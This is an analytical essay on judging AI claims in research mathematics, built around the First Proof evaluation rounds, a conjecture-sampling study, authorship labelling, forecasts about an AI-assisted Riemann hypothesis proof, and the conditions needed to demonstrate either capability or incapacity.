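Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the problems were poorly suited to showing whether AI had improved. The five that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. To detect an improvement, a test needs problems that the new system would probably solve and the old one probably wouldn't. This criticism would apply even if the companies had disclosed everything.

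### First Proof's first round

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians began a project called First Proof. Their paper, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had not made the answers public. They posted the answers in encrypted form, invited anyone to try the questions, and released the key about a week later. None of the mathematicians worked for an AI company or took money from one for the project.

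The First Proof team tested the questions on AI models while choosing them, and turned off the settings that let companies train on their chats. Two of the questions still had contamination problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof for the ninth question already existed, and that an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof for the first. The models still failed to fill in the gaps in the sketch, so having seen part of an answer doesn't guarantee success.

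In the organisers' tests, with one attempt per problem, public models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. OpenAI got better results from an unreleased model. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked it for clearer proofs after hearing from experts. For some problems they presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". The model was still in training, so the answers came from several versions of it. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation, and withdrew its claim to have solved the second problem.

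By March, five of OpenAI's proofs and about six by Google's system Aletheia appeared to be correct, according to Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026). Together the two companies had at least partly solved as many as eight problems, while people using public models had solved three between them. Google said nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers couldn't verify this. They therefore couldn't tell whether the companies had better models, better software or undisclosed human help.

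Abouzaid and colleagues had said from the start that the first round wasn't a benchmark. Ten questions were too few, and they hadn't specified how to grade the answers. Grading was difficult because many wrong proofs were convincing. Daniel Litt said the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the correct solutions.

### The second and third rounds

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each system had to be a public model or a harness built on public models, and it had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human input. The people who contributed the problems had written down beforehand how new their arguments were and how hard they thought the problems would be.

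Two or three experts graded each answer, and the organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When the experts couldn't decide whether a gap was minor, the organisers asked them whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction themselves.

The third round, in October, had similar rules but penalised wrong answers, so that a system without a good proof would do better to submit nothing. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). These are the numbers of problems, out of ten, that each system solved:

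| System | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot, an academic harness | 5 | Not entered |
| Momus, an academic harness | 1 | Not entered |
| MerLean, an academic harness | Not entered | 4 |
| Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | Not entered | 3 |
| Humanize, a harness for the open model Kimi K3 | Not entered | 0 |

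In October, each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) puts the cost of the whole test at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

The contributors' advance statements make some of the June results easier to interpret. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem related to his published proof about paper Möbius bands, which are strips with a half twist. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his proof, and two of them reused his labels without citing him. These solutions showed that the three systems could find a relevant argument and apply it in a new setting, but not that they could have invented it.

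ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation was more original. The contributors had taken four to five weeks to produce their proof. ProofCouncil's proof was different and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

The referees also caught errors that a less expert reader might have missed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of one statement relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and it does not appear in Guth's paper.

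First Proof only partly meets the last condition, repetition. Each system tried ten different problems but had only one attempt at each, so we don't know whether it would solve the same ones again. If the ten problems were a random sample from a larger set, GPT-6 Astra's seven successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 per cent for its success rate on that set. Comparisons between rounds are also rough, because each round had new problems and the maximum length of the human proofs rose from five pages to eight and then twelve.

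*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for claims of this kind, with blanks for which tools can do which tasks, at what cost, with how much human supervision, how often and how well. For October, one could write that GPT-6 Astra, for $36 and without human input, solved seven of ten unpublished research problems on its first attempt, with adequate citations in four of its ten answers. This is much easier to check than "AI can do research mathematics".

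### Counting every attempt

First Proof used carefully chosen problems, so its results don't show how AI would do on whatever mathematicians happen to be wondering about. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 200 papers that contained open conjectures, most of them posted since February 2026, and picked one conjecture at random from each. They gave all 200 conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol, the unresolved ones to a stronger model, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

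The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, 82 of them on the first pass, at a median cost of about a dollar per conjecture. Jenne and colleagues also reported the failures, so readers can tell how many conjectures they tried. But a new instance of the same model, rather than experts, checked the answers. It accepted 84 per cent, but it may miss the same errors as the instance that wrote them.

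Their study also shows how hard it is to define success beforehand. One counterexample was a graph with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who made those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases and forgotten to say so. The model succeeded by the exact wording, but if the standard is the question the mathematician cared about, it found a drafting error. About 60 per cent of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes were on a specialist's standard list of things to try.

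### Recording who did what

First Proof excludes human help, but most researchers who use AI work with it. To account for human help, Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician on the ProofCouncil team, labelled every paragraph of a paper as human- or AI-written and linked to the prompts and conversations. The paper, described in The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, is about a problem that he says GPT-5 solved on its own. Gemini 3 Pro also contributed proofs, Claude wrote some of the text, and other AI tools produced Lean code.

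A label shows who wrote a paragraph but not necessarily who had the idea, since a model may write up an approach that a mathematician suggested. The linked conversations are more informative because readers can look for the first mention of an idea. Readers would also need the conversations that led nowhere to know how many attempts the result took. The Decoder points out that labelling takes time and could become impractical as AI becomes an everyday tool. Labelling seems most worthwhile when someone claims that a model worked alone.

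### The AI effect

Even a careful demonstration may not persuade someone who stops treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This habit is called the AI effect. Chess is the usual example. Many people considered it a test of intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and then dismissed it as mere calculation.

It can be reasonable to drop a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it. Someone in 1980 might have said that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. The machine that eventually won couldn't hold a conversation, so that claim was false, and people were right to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that the computer couldn't really play chess.

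Tao's *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach* gives a reason to expect more cases like this. He thinks AI is acquiring "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve many kinds of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, such as brute force or tricks from the training data. In people, cleverness and intelligence tend to go together, but he considers them much less closely connected in AI. If he is right, a test that works well for people may be a poor guide to a machine's other abilities. That is a reason to test those abilities directly, but not to discount the problems the machine has solved.

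One way to tell a fair objection from an excuse is to check whether the critic also applies it to failures. After the 2025 Olympiad, some mathematicians said that contest problems have little to do with research. Kevin Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. His point would have been just as true if the models had scored zero, so anyone who accepts it can't also cite AI's earlier failures at the Olympiad as evidence that it can't do research.

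### What the Riemann forecasts settled

A sufficiently specific prediction prevents both sides from changing the standard later. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, published in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy" that there would be AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year, as former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted. By the following July, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But the two men had no agreed definition of a world-class mathematician, so they could still dispute whether Schmidt was right.

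A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a specific enough result to settle a bet. In the same month, Litt wrote that an AI-generated proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, though he added that AI might soon overcome some or all of the obstacles to research. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 16 months later.

Forecasts with probabilities can be scored. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10 per cent chance that any further problem on the Clay Institute's list would be solved by the end of 2026. One proof doesn't show that they were wrong, because things with a 10 per cent chance do happen. But if a rival had said 40 per cent, the proof would favour the rival's view of AI by 4 to 1. Claude's estimate of 0.05 per cent for a 40-day window did worse, since the proof would favour a forecast of 5 per cent for the same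 window by 100 to 1.

These forecasts settle whether AI progressed faster than people expected, but not whether the proof is evidence of other abilities. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis a marker for dangerously advanced AI, and it had been a symbol of such AI for years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turned the solar system into computing material in order to prove it. Bostrom was warning about what a powerful AI might do in pursuit of a goal, not predicting what else a system could do if it could prove the hypothesis. To test the proof's value as a marker, someone would have had to predict beforehand that the first system to prove the hypothesis could also do another specific task, such as running a company for a year.

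The marker may also turn out to be less demanding than people thought. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. They are still checking it, but if it is correct, one person was able to find a proof without AI.

### Showing that a system can't do something

A failure can have misleading explanations too, and a convincing demonstration of incapacity has to rule them out.

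| Condition | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The tester states beforehand what counts as failure, and a capable solver would pass under the same conditions | Nobody could have met the standard |
| The task requires the ability in question and little else | An odd format or a misleading resemblance to a familiar question caused the mistake |
| Graders don't know who wrote the answer, and can recognise a correct one they didn't expect | Prejudice or a narrow answer key |
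| The tester reports successes as well as failures | Someone collected only the mistakes |
| The tester uses a strong current model, working software, suitable tools and enough time, and records them all | A poor set-up |
| The model keeps failing on varied tasks, despite serious efforts to help it | Bad luck or one bad prompt |

Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* overlooks the first condition. No person took First Proof's second test. The organisers chose problems that people had already solved, so the human score was bound to be perfect. Two mathematicians had spent four to five months on one of those problems, while each AI system had 24 hours for all ten. The result shows that the systems couldn't solve every problem, but not how a mathematician would have done under the same rules.

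Some failures in the same round had little to do with mathematics. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for the sixth problem because of errors in its connection to OpenAI's model, although that model solved the problem on its own. Faults also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Momus's single success is a poor measure of what Gemini could do.

Even when it works properly, the software around a model (its harness) can limit how well the model performs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a harness that let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. A more elaborate harness can also produce worse results. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's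 two base models, but MerLean solved four problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven.

Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, as the penalty for wrong answers encouraged it to do, and answered three of the other five correctly. Declining suggests that it hadn't found a proof it could rely on, but a tester should report such cases separately from wrong proofs.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) comes closer to a convincing demonstration of incapacity. It gave five models one attempt each at 68 open conjectures, with 72 hours and a $300 budget per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Because the testers had underestimated its price, GPT-6 Astra actually had more than $500 per attempt. It disproved a third conjecture for $405, which the testers didn't count, and failed on the rest even with the extra money. These failures are good evidence that the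 models couldn't reliably resolve such conjectures with that much time and money. They don't show that the models can't do research mathematics, since GPT-6 Astra solved most of First Proof's October problems.

### A dull essay and a famous proof

One of Belcher's students handed in a paper about Africa's diverse literary works. It meets some of these conditions as evidence that AI lacks an ability. Belcher's standard for a good paper existed before chatbots, and many students meet it. But she doesn't know how the student used AI.

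The professor may also be counting mostly failures, because good AI-assisted papers are harder to recognise. Suppose a class hands in 100 AI-assisted papers, 70 dull and 30 good. If she recognises AI in 60 of the dull ones and 3 of the good ones, 95 per cent of the AI papers she knows about will be dull. A brilliant paper would also be hard to interpret, because she wouldn't know how many drafts the student had thrown away or how much of it the student had written.

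A professor who wants to show that AI can't write a good paper for her course could give several of the best current models the assignment, the reading list and time to revise. A colleague could mix the results with students' papers and remove the names, and she could set a passing grade before reading any. If the AI papers kept failing across several assignments, she would have a strong case that those models can't do the work.

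The proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets the first three conditions for showing capability. The question was much older than AI, nobody had published a proof, and Lean checked the result independently of anyone's opinion of it. The record of attempts and human help is less complete. Alpöge credits Claude with particular steps in his note, but he wrote it afterwards, and it can't replace a full set of conversations. Nobody can repeat the test either, because future models will have seen the proof. A tester could learn more about what Claude can do without Alpöge by giving the same version other famous open problems, with no expert to guide it.

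One failure at such a problem is very weak evidence that AI can't solve it. Claude's attempt in August failed, but AI did the job within three months.
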